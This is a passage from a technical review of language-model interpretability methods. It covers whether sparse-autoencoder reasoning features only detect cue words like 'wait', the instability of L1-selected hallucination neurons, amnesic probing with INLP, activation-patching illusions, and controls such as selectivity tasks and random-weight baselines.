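For example, let a = b = 1 and λ = 0.4, so the threshold is 0.2. The cue shrinks to 0.8 and so keeps 64% of its squared length for any k. The table gives the exact expected share that the varied part keeps, which is lower than the theorem's bound.

| Directions in the varied part | Typical size in each | Squared length kept |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% |
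| 25 | 0.2 | 15% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.0006% |

Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep the K largest numbers. The share of the varied part that remains is at most on the order of K log k / k.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the varied part spreads evenly across the 400 directions. Suppose instead that only four are active at a time, each with a size of 0.5. The squared length is still 1, but each active direction now keeps 0.3, so 36% of the squared length survives. Reasoning may well be like this if it consists of recognisable moves, such as checking a special case or abandoning a plan. The mathematics also doesn't require v₁ to be a word. If a model added the same vector to its hidden state whenever it reasoned, that vector would survive just as well as "wait". The theorem therefore shows that sparsity favours whatever stays the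 same across reasoning texts, but experiments are needed to determine whether that is a cue word. Ma and colleagues present the theorem only as motivation for their experiments.

### Inserting cue words into ordinary text

They tested six open models, five of which were not trained specifically for reasoning. Their reasoning texts came from s1K, a set of hard maths problems with detailed solutions, and from General Inquiry, which covers many subjects. The texts without reasoning came from the Pile, a large general collection. They cut all texts into 64-token passages, recorded each SAE feature's highest activation in each passage, and took the 100 features with the largest d as candidates.

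For each candidate, they found the tokens that activated it most in the reasoning texts and inserted three of them into passages from the Pile. They also tried inserting short phrases, and tokens together with the words that usually precede them. An SAE feature that tracks reasoning should hardly respond to these insertions, because a few added words do not turn a passage into reasoning. They measured the response as d between the altered and unaltered passages, and classified each candidate by its strongest response to any kind of insertion. A response was large if d was at least 0.8, medium if it was at least 0.5 and small if it was at least 0.2. The table gives the percentage of candidates in each class for some of the configurations (combinations of model, layer and dataset).

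| Model and layer | Reasoning texts | Large | Medium | Small | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 27 | s1K | 66% | 9% | 14% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | s1K | 23% | 6% | 16% | 55% |
| DeepSeek's 8B reasoning model, layer 19 | s1K | 46% | 12% | 19% | 23% |
| DeepSeek's 8B reasoning model, layer 19 | General Inquiry | 25% | 14% | 20% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | s1K | 37% | 18% | 28% | 17% |
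| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | General Inquiry | 1% | 7% | 35% | 57% |

In the 14 main configurations, 45% to 90% of the candidates responded at least slightly. Across all 22 configurations, which include three more models and two other ways of ranking candidates, the range was 43% to 96%.

These figures include some weak responses. At a d of 0.2, a randomly chosen altered passage activates the SAE feature more than a randomly chosen unaltered one only about 56% of the time. Features with large responses made up 23% to 66% of the candidates in the main configurations, and very few in the two Gemma 2 models. Still, the average response in the main configurations had a d between 0.52 and 1.47, so a few inserted words often raised activation about as much as a real reasoning text did. The baseline was the same text with nothing inserted, so we can't tell how much of the increase would have come from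 inserting any out-of-place words.

### Counterexamples written by a language model

Ma and colleagues then examined up to 20 candidate SAE features per configuration that had barely responded to the insertions. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro each feature's top tokens and some passages that activated it, and asked the model to guess what the feature detects. Gemini then wrote texts that fitted the guess but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased the reasoning passages while keeping their content.

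A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the SAE feature at more than half of the feature's maximum on the original reasoning passages. A paraphrase counted if its activation was below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each, and it also gave the final verdict.

It classified none of the 248 candidates from the main configurations, and none of the 126 from the other configurations, as genuine reasoning features. It rejected 236 of the 248 with high confidence. Many candidates responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "I need to figure out", and others to formal phrases such as "We are given".

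A search this persistent might also find counterexamples for SAE features whose meaning nobody disputes, such as one for French text. Running the same procedure on some of those features would help show how strong the evidence from the result of zero is. The examples also depend on Gemini's judgement of what counts as reasoning, and a text that begins "Let's break down" may well contain reasoning.

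### How strict the definition is

Ma and colleagues count an SAE feature as a genuine reasoning feature only if it is much more active on reasoning than on other text, does not respond to other text that contains typical reasoning phrases, and stays active when the reasoning is reworded. A feature that responds both to the word "wait" and to real changes of plan would fail this test, even though it carries some information about reasoning. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that their result does not rule out models encoding reasoning across many SAE features at once, or in a non-linear form.

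The experiments also use models that read reasoning written by others. A model can read someone else's algebra without doing the algebra itself, so even an SAE feature that passed every test might only detect that the text contains reasoning.

They used the SAE that Galichin and colleagues had trained, but chose candidates from it by their own contrast, so they did not specifically test the 46 SAE features that Galichin and colleagues had picked. There is some separate evidence for those 46. Galichin and colleagues trained another SAE on the base model, before its reasoning training, and looked for features with nearly the same directions. They found none of the 46 there, and only 4% after training that SAE further on reasoning texts. When they used the reasoning model as well as reasoning texts, they found 51% to 60%. A simple detector of "wait" should have appeared in the base model too,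 since the texts contained the same words. But Galichin and colleagues note that reasoning training may have rotated the direction of such a detector, in which case their method would miss it.

They also steered the model along the directions of 46 SAE features, one at a time. Nine features raised the score on a set of maths problems by at least half a point, 29 made little difference and eight lowered it by up to four points. The best result on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, was a rise from 53.3% to 66.7%, or four more problems solved.

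Ma and colleagues steered Gemma 3 12B with each of their top three candidate features. Accuracy on AIME was 26.7% without steering and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with the three features. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it was 37.9% without steering and 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3% with it. They describe the changes as minimal or negative, but 13.6% is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the steering probably disrupted the model's answers. They give little weight to such tests, whether accuracy rises or falls. Steering towards "wait" could make a model write "wait" more often and then recheck its work, which might raise its score even if the SAE feature detected only the word.

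### Later work on the same problem

In a later paper with Galichin, *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) reported a similar confound in a reward model, which scores the steps of a mathematical solution. They compared its activations on texts by three reasoning models and four ordinary maths models, and found 50 SAE features that were reliably more active on the reasoning models' texts. Ten responded to mathematical content or the structure of the argument, and the other 40 responded to whitespace, special characters and similar details of presentation. These features come from a model that grades reasoning, so the result does not settle what the 46 detect.

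SAEs may depend less on cue words when they are trained on longer spans of text. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, point out that "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" describes a change of plan without the word "wait", while "Please wait by the entrance" contains the word without any change of plan. They trained SAEs on Qwen3.5-9B-Base using the average hidden state of 32 to 512 tokens instead of single tokens. When they removed the cue words from passages about changes of plan, the best feature from one of these SAEs still detected 66% of the passages, compared with under 5% for two SAEs trained on single tokens. That feature also rarely responded to passages that kept the cue words but had no change of plan.

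The new SAEs were sparse too, so sparsity alone doesn't make an SAE rely on cue words. But the 66% result is for one of the five kinds of reasoning studied. As with probes, averaging also favours features that run through a whole passage, so the SAE feature may partly track the kind of story in which plans change.

### SAEs trained on random networks

Single-token SAE features can look convincing because they score well on standard tests. In one such test, auto-interpretability, a language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes an explanation of it. A language model then uses the explanation to judge whether marked tokens in other passages activate the feature. A feature for the word "the" should score very well on this test.

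Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this test on SAEs for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and for copies of these models with random weights. In the largest model, the AUROC scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. Even a random network gives a word similar hidden states each time it occurs, so an SAE can learn to detect the word. As a control, the researchers gave every occurrence of every token a new random vector, and the score fell to near chance.

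Some results did differ between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each SAE feature's activation spread over different tokens. In the trained models this spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers encode more abstract features, while in the random ones it stayed low. The trained versions of the smallest models also had clearly better auto-interpretability scores than the random ones, and earlier work on chess models found a clear advantage for training. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score cannot establish that SAEs find more in trained models, but they do not claim that SAEs find nothing more there.

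Korznikov and colleagues then kept the language model trained and restricted the SAE instead. In some versions they fixed the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values, and in another they limited how far the decoder's directions could move. Interpretability was 0.87 for the restricted SAEs and 0.90 for ordinary ones, and the scores for finding labelled concepts were 0.69 and 0.72. The version with movable directions is a less severe test than it may seem, because the limit left considerable room for learning. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but it could still reach 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that.

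### Hallucination neurons

Some researchers look for concepts in single neurons, the individual numbers inside a layer's MLP, and run into a related problem. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) re-examined Gao and colleagues' 2025 claim that a tiny set of neurons predicts and influences hallucination, the tendency of models to present false answers as fact.

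The method trains a linear probe on all neurons with an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights and pushes most of them to zero. The neurons with non-zero weights are the supposed hallucination neurons. But if two neurons, A and B, always have the same activation, the probe's output depends only on the sum of their weights, w_A + w_B. If that sum has to be 1, the penalty |w_A| + |w_B| is 1 whether all the weight is on A, all on B or half on each. If B's activations are 1% larger in the training data, the probe can produce the same output with a weight of 0.99 on B, so B gets all the weight and A is not selected. A different sample might favour A. An L2 penalty, which adds up squared weights, is 1 for either neuron alone but 0.5 for an equal split, so it keeps both.

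Cavus and colleagues generated ten answers to each question with Gemma 3 4B, which has 348,160 neurons. They kept only the questions that the model got right all ten times or wrong all ten times, and trained probes to tell the two groups apart. The probes used between four and ten neurons and reached an AUROC of 0.97 on biomedical questions (BioASQ), about 0.81 on trivia (TriviaQA) and 0.63 on questions from web searches (NQ-Open).

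They then checked whether the chosen neurons were special. They looked for other neurons whose activations correlated above 0.7 with those of a chosen neuron, repeated the selection on resampled data, and compared the chosen set with the neurons that had the largest weights under an L2 penalty. They measured the overlap between two resampled sets as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

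| Questions | Neurons chosen | With a correlated neuron outside the set | Overlap between resampled sets | Also chosen under L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

Training the probe therefore selected among neurons that carry much of the same information, and a different sample often led to a different selection. The neurons were not perfect substitutes, because two neurons with a correlation of 0.7 share only about half of their variation. But the probe trained on NQ-Open reached an AUROC of 0.81 on BioASQ, even though the sets for the two datasets had no neuron in common. The TriviaQA and BioASQ sets shared four neurons, far more than chance would produce, so the selection was not completely arbitrary.

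The probes may also have detected something other than hallucination. Questions that a model always gets wrong probably contain more unfamiliar names than those it always gets right. Cavus and colleagues counted explicit refusals as wrong answers, so a question that the model declined to answer ten times would have gone into the hallucination group. A neuron that responds to the wording of refusals could help the probe identify such questions.

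Cavus and colleagues switched off the chosen neurons on TriviaQA, and accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. They take this statistically significant drop as evidence that the neurons influence hallucination. Switching off random neurons from the same layers gave an accuracy of 48.2%, so more than half of the 2.4-point drop may not depend on which neurons they chose.

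## Whether removing or changing a feature settles the matter

Cavus and colleagues switched neurons off to see whether the model's answers would change. The reasoning is that if a model uses a feature, removing it from the hidden state should make the output worse, and replacing its value should change the output to match. But the analyst first has to find the feature, usually with a probe or another trained tool, and any confound in that tool carries over to the intervention.

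### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed grammatical information from BERT's hidden states and measured how well BERT could still predict words. Their removal method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the hidden states.
2. Subtract from every state the part that lies along the probe's direction.
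3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until a probe does at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.

For a yes-or-no property and a probe with weights w, the second step is

h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w

Taking the dot product of both sides with w gives w · h′ = 0, so this probe assigns every state the same score. For a property with several labels, the probe has a matrix W with one row of weights per label, and a projection P removes the directions of all the rows at once, so that WPh = 0. A new probe may still find the property along other directions, so the procedure repeats.

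Deleting anything from a hidden state can lower the model's accuracy, so Elazar and colleagues added two controls. In the first, they deleted the same number of random directions. In the second, they attached the property's true label to each altered state, as a vector of 32 numbers, and retrained the part of the model that follows. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the drop.

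The table gives the results for BERT's last layer. The input included the word BERT had to predict, so the model's accuracy was about 94% before any feature was removed.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Word prediction after removal | After random removal | With labels restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
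| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5% (13.2%) | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

A probe can easily find phrase boundaries in BERT's representations, but BERT predicts words just as well when that information is removed. Removing coarse part of speech lowers its accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowers it by only about four. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, removing part of speech hurt accuracy most on particles and conjunctions. Accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78.0% to 4.3%, and in one sentence BERT predicted "rotate" in place of "and". Accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%.

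The result for dependency labels, such as subject or object, shows little. INLP deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's hidden state, and deleting that many at random was almost as destructive. Restoring the labels didn't repair the damage. Elazar and colleagues found that adding labels and retraining improves even an intact BERT by three or four points, so a full recovery would be about 97 or 98%. Recovery reaches that level for coarse part of speech, but falls about five points short for fine part of speech and more than 20 short for dependency labels, so in those two cases INLP removed more than the property.

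Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the effect of removing the property (a rank correlation of 0.085). Six properties are too few to rule out a relation, but the phrase-boundary result alone shows that a probe can score highly on a property at a layer where the model doesn't use it.

### Deleting the wrong feature

INLP deletes whatever its probes rely on. Kumar, Tan and Sharma prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can rely on a correlated feature even when the concept's own features would give it perfect accuracy. This happens because a linear probe trained for long enough on separable data tends towards the boundary with the widest margin (the distance to the nearest examples), and a correlated feature can widen the margin without improving accuracy.

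Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. The sign of the first gives the concept to be removed, and the sign of the second gives the answer to the model's task.

| Text | Original state | After one round of INLP |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| B | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| C | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| D | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |

A probe for the concept could classify all four texts correctly using the first number alone, with a margin of 1. A probe that adds the two numbers also classifies every text correctly, and its margin is √2, or about 1.41. The widest-margin probe therefore points along (1, 1), and INLP deletes that direction.

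Before the deletion, a task classifier that uses only the second number was right on all four texts. After it, the classifier can no longer tell A from C. The projection also moves a new text with the state (3, 1) to (1, −1), so the classifier's answer flips because of a concept it didn't use before. A second round of INLP can still separate B from D, so it deletes the remaining direction and leaves every text at (0, 0). An analyst who saw task accuracy collapse would wrongly conclude that the classifier had used the concept.

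The general result requires only that the task features also separate the concept's labels among the examples nearest the boundary. The first round of removal then damages the task features or mixes them with the concept. Later rounds can't undo this, and enough rounds can erase everything. The proof assumes that the concept and the task occupy separate coordinates, which should make clean removal easier than in a real model.

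Kumar and colleagues also tested this on RoBERTa. They trained a classifier to detect contradictions in MultiNLI, using examples whose hypotheses either all had a negation word or all lacked one, so the classifier couldn't learn to rely on negation. They then removed negation with INLP, training its probes on data in which the negation and contradiction labels agreed to varying degrees. The classifier's accuracy fell to chance when the labels agreed in 60% or more of the examples, but not when they agreed in half.

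Stopping the removal earlier is not safe either. In an artificial dataset, the classifier's task was to detect number words, and the concept to be removed was sentence length. When the two agreed 80% of the time, accuracy began to drop after several rounds of removal. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before the removal began.

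The controls in amnesic probing would catch only some of these mistakes. Deleting a few random directions from a large hidden state does little harm, so the mistaken deletion would look specific to the concept by comparison. Restoring the concept's labels should reveal the mistake if the concept and the task are unrelated, because the labels can't replace the lost task feature. But if the concept and task labels agree in 90% of examples, a retrained classifier can get 90% right from the restored labels alone. The BERT results could have the same problem, because part of speech correlates with many other properties of a word.

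*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) proposes two less disruptive ways to remove a property, which should avoid deleting hundreds of directions. Mean projection deletes the direction between the classes' average states, and LEACE makes those averages equal while changing the states as little as possible. Neither can separate a concept from its correlates, because a correlated feature's average also differs between the two classes, and equalising the averages removes that difference too.

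### Patching a direction that the model does not use

Activation patching replaces a feature instead of deleting it. The analyst runs the model on a source text, stores a hidden state or another internal vector, and puts it into a run on a second text. If the model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Paris" after receiving a state from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, that state probably carries the location. To patch only one direction v of length one, the analyst changes the second text's vector h to

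h + (v · h_source − v · h) v

and leaves everything perpendicular to v alone.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how such a patch can change the output through a direction that the model doesn't normally use. In their toy network, an input x produces three internal numbers (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃ = x

The first number varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is zero for every input. Only the third passes the input on. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between the first two numbers, changes the vector from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 5, so the network appears to store its input along that direction. But the patch produced this output by using the variation in the disconnected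 number to activate the dormant one.

They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model. The task was to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with the name that occurs only once. To look for a direction that encodes the order of the two names, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it has the desired effect. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. At 100%, the two names are equally likely on average, and a negative figure means the preference grew.

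| Location in layer 8 | Learned direction | Without its disconnected part | Everything at that location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Hidden state after the layer | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

The MLP computes 3,072 internal numbers but writes its result into a hidden state of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions inside it can't affect its output. The direction learned in the MLP depended heavily on these dimensions. Makelov and colleagues still found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They regard the direction in the hidden state as faithful to the model's computation because it passes the same tests and closely matches the direction later attention heads respond to.

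### The dispute over the illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They tested the third number of the toy network, which does carry the input, by removing the disconnected part. Only 20% of the patch's effect remained, and the output was 1.8 instead of 5, so a correct answer seems to fail the test. More generally, they argue that real inputs also cause variation in disconnected dimensions, so even a faithful direction can have a disconnected part.

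The 20% depends on whether the vector is rescaled after its disconnected part is removed. Removing that part leaves the vector shorter than length one, and patching along a direction requires a vector of length one. Wu and colleagues say the original code did rescale it. With rescaling, the patched vector is (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the faithful direction passes the test. But the misleading direction also passes, because its connected part lies along the same line. The toy network is therefore too simple to show whether the test works.

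Their objection to the GPT-2 result is stronger. The patch inside the MLP made the model choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. But a model can lose about half of its preference for the right name without changing its answer, for example when its probability for that name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually contribute to an answer and that three patches of this size would be enough to flip it. Both sides accept that the patch changed the probabilities, but they disagree about whether losing half of the preference is an effect worth explaining.

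The comparison with patching the whole MLP, which had the opposite effect, is more telling. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) generalise this comparison in *Whose Effect Is It?*, proving that for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole state. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the other parts move the output in the opposite direction. In the toy network, the misleading direction raises the output by 4, the perpendicular direction within the first two numbers lowers it by 4, and the third number raises it by 4, for a total of 4.

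Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to how DAS learns its directions. Its usual objective rewards every increase in the probability of the desired answer, so DAS selects parts of the state with unusually large effects. In one test on film reviews, a direction learned from the last hidden state of Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the answer three times as far as copying that entire state. When they instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the whole input, the directions' effects came close to that target across fourteen models. They propose whole-state patching as the reference for every learned direction because it involves no training. However, patching the whole state may have little effect even when the model uses parts of it, because the effects of those parts can cancel out.

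### Flexible alignments fit random networks

DAS looks for linear directions, but a model might encode a feature in a more complicated form. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) extended the search to such forms. They used a reversible neural network to translate a hidden state into new coordinates, swapped some of these coordinates between two texts, and translated the result back. They trained this network to make the model's output after each swap match that of a simple algorithm chosen in advance. The score is the share of swaps for which the outputs match.

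If the translation between a network's hidden states and an algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complicated, it can provably match almost any network to any algorithm that solves the same task. Even a random network usually gives different inputs different hidden states, so each state identifies its input. A flexible enough translation can group these states by any variable the analyst chooses and map each one to a state that produces the required output. The proof also assumes that every layer has some state leading to each possible output, and that the network already solves the task.

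The last assumption was unnecessary in practice. Sutter and colleagues used the same kind of name task as Makelov and colleagues, with an algorithm that first determines the order of the names. Their translations reached 100% on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a translation with eight layers scored nearly perfectly at every stage, including before training.

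These translations did not learn a general rule about name order, since they scored low on test sentences with names absent from their training data. A linear translation was much harder to fit to an untrained model, and its score rose roughly in step with the model's own ability. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but could not turn it into a formal argument for linear methods. Even the linear translation sometimes scored higher than the model on the task. An intervention trained to produce an effect can therefore supply some of the computation that an analyst attributes to the model.

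### Tracing how a change spreads

In *Perturbation*, Rozner and Shain (2026) fine-tune a model on a single deliberately wrong example and measure which other examples change with it, so they don't have to search for a direction. For instance, they might train a model to prefer the nonsense word "glam" to "duck" in "A duck quacks". If the model represents the animal and the food separately, the probability of "glam" should increase more in other sentences about the animal than in sentences about the food. They measure how far the effect of training spreads by the change in the log-odds of the new word over the old one.

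One experiment removed the ending "-er" from a word, so that "taller" became "tall", to test whether the change would spread to other comparatives but not to nouns like "teacher". In RoBERTa-large, the average spread was 1.73 within the same class of word and practically zero between classes. The AUROC for telling pairs of the same class from mixed pairs was 0.89, compared with 0.52 for the same network with random weights. In the random network, the change spread mainly between words that shared a token, a surface similarity that training had largely replaced with a grammatical one.

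Perturbation experiments can also control closely for wording. In Pythia 1.4B, Rozner and Shain studied sentences like "I know who the man liked", where "who" stands for the missing object of "liked". They compared how much the change spread to other sentences of this kind and to nearly identical sentences without a missing object. Early in training, it spread about equally to both, and the amount depended on which words the sentences shared. After about 2,000 steps, it spread more to the sentences with a missing object.

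The method has limits, most of which Rozner and Shain state themselves. Its conclusions depend on which examples and controls the researcher chooses. Words split into several tokens give less reliable results, and the current version can't test a next-token model on tasks that need the words after the target. The method can show that a model treats two examples alike, but not how or where it encodes what they share. A change could also spread through shared contexts instead of the grammatical class, because comparatives often come before "than" and nouns like "teacher" often follow "the".

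### What a success or a failure licenses

A successful intervention shows that the altered part of the hidden state can affect the measured output on the inputs tested. The analyst may still have mislabeled that part. A part labeled "contradiction" may encode negation, and the part altered in Sahoo and colleagues' steering experiment may encode the dataset rather than the type of reasoning. A successful patch also leaves open whether the model normally uses that part or whether the patch has pushed the model into a state that no real text produces.

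If removing a feature has no effect, that shows only that the model didn't need what was removed, at that layer and for those inputs. BERT didn't need the phrase boundaries in its last layer for words it could see. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words, removing phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. Removal from the middle layers had the largest effect. INLP also removes only what a linear probe can find. When they removed coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, later layers recovered most of it, and probes there scored only about 6 to 13 points lower than usual.

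Removing a feature the model uses may also have no effect if the model has a backup. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes this as overdetermination, where several pathways are each enough to produce the same behaviour. If a model encodes tense in two places and needs only one, deleting either one alone leaves the output unchanged. Deleting both would show that the model uses tense, but the analyst would first have to know about the second copy.

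## Which controls rule out which explanations

When analysts use a probe to choose what to alter in a model, any confound in the probe carries over to the intervention, so they also have to test the probe itself. Several standard controls each rule out a particular explanation for a high probe score, but a probe can pass most of them and still track the wrong feature.

### Random labels for every word

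If "bank" is always a noun in the training data, a probe that recognises the word can simply memorise "noun". To measure how easily a probe can do this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave it a second task. They assigned every word a random label and kept that label for every occurrence of the word, whatever the context. In their part-of-speech experiment, which used 45 tags, "bank" might always count as an adverb and "ran" as a number. A probe can predict such labels only by identifying the word and remembering its label. They then calculated

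selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table gives their results for the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Multilayer, far fewer hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

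The large multilayer probe can learn almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so we can learn little about ELMo from the probe's 97.3% accuracy. The probe could have memorised the real tags, though this doesn't prove that it did. Its errors suggest that it also combined simpler clues. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", it often labelled "Systems" as a plural name, and Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined separate signs that the word was plural and that it was a name.

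Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on the first, but it was more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe was more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

A control task can't detect a confound in the hidden state. The invented truth probe that reads only a statement's length scores 95% on truth, but about 50% when each subject in the statements gets a random yes-or-no label, because it can't learn those labels. Its selectivity is 45 points, close to the maximum of 50, so it passes as easily as a tense probe that reads "-ed". Barez and colleagues take high selectivity to indicate that the representation encodes the target property. A more cautious interpretation is that the probe isn't just memorising.

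### Control accuracy depends on the model too

Hewitt and Liang intended the control task to measure the probe alone. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested whether it does by running the same control on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. Besides ordinary probes, they used a method without a separate classifier, which learns vectors to place before the input so that GPT-2 itself outputs the part of speech while its weights stay fixed.

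| Method | Real task, GPT-2 | Control, GPT-2 | Real task, random weights | Control, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Multilayer probe | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |

Control accuracy fell for all three methods when the weights were random, so it depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. A plausible reason is that pretraining makes it easier to tell which word a state belongs to. The two controls also rank the methods in opposite orders. Prompting has the lowest selectivity, which suggests that it memorises the most, but on the random network it barely beats always guessing the most common tag (12.6%), which suggests that it learns the least on its own.

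Selectivity is also hard to compare between tasks. Wang and colleagues studied Pythia models during pretraining and found negative selectivity at every checkpoint for two properties of sentence structure: how far a word is from the word it depends on, and how deep it is in the sentence's syntax tree. Both properties depend on context, whereas a probe can solve the control task from the word alone. Selectivity still rose steadily during training, so a negative value didn't mean the models were learning nothing about these properties. For word sequences, selectivity was instead higher than the real probe's score, because no sequence appeared in both the training and test data and the control probe therefore did worse than predicting the average.

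*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes models for the characters in a word, argues that control tasks are unnecessary when the training and test tokens don't overlap, because a probe can't have memorised labels for tokens it wasn't trained on. This does rule out memorising, but a probe for letters can still use the length of a new token, as the letter probes on GPT-J apparently did.

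### Adapting the control to position

A probe can use a token's position as well as its identity. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (November 2026), Mehrafarin and Konstas took hidden states from a model's written reasoning and patched them into runs where the model had to answer immediately. They labelled each state by whether the patch led to the right answer and trained probes to predict this label. Patching states from early in the reasoning led to the right answer more often, so a probe could do well just by estimating each state's position.

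They therefore built two controls. One gives all states at the same position the same random label, which a probe can predict only by identifying the position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Each position keeps its success rate, but the labels no longer depend on anything else in the state.

The average AUROC over 25 tasks in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.836 for the real labels, 0.615 for the random position labels and 0.552 for the shuffled ones. A probe that uses only each position's success rate therefore scores only a little above chance. The results for Qwen 2.5 7B were similar. These controls rule out position as the main explanation, but they would not detect a probe that relied on, say, whether the current token is a number, because shuffling also breaks the link between token type and the labels.

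Another control keeps the labels and tests the probe separately on different parts of the text. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) did this for probes that identify steps in reasoning. In Qwen3-8B, AUROC was between 0.916 and 0.973 in each fifth of the reasoning, so the probes did more than distinguish beginnings from endings.

### Networks with random weights

Amnesic probing deletes random directions as a control, to measure how much damage any deletion would do. The equivalent control for a probe is a network with random weights, which shows what score the probe would reach without pretraining.

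*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found places in its brain whose signals appeared to predict the emotional content of the pictures. Some matched by chance because the researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reports a similar result from a BERT model with random weights, in which several directions of variation correlated with the sentiment of film reviews. Correcting for multiple tests would remove those correlations, but it would not help where probes on both trained and random networks really do perform better than chance.

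For such cases, the paper proposes training the same probe on B random networks and counting the number k that score at least as high as the pretrained one. The p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If three of 100 random networks match or beat the pretrained one, p = 4/101, or about 0.04. If none does, p = 1/101, or about 0.01. The formula adds one to both counts because the pretrained network is one of the 101 being ranked. If it were no different from the others, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it would rank first with probability 1/101. Twenty random networks are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05 if none matches or beats the pretrained one, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

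The paper applied this test with 100 random networks to three properties:

- **Sentiment.** Probes on every layer of BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks.
- **Parts of speech.** Only BERT's middle layers were significantly better. The other layers still contain this information, but much of it is available from the words alone.
- **The location of places.** Here the researchers kept the token vectors of a small Pythia model and randomised only the layers above them. The token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. After the random layers, the figure fell to about 38%. The pretrained layers did better than that, clearly so near the output.

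Randomising all of the model's weights tests whether pretraining contributed to the score. Randomising all of them except the token vectors tests whether the pretrained layers added anything to those vectors.

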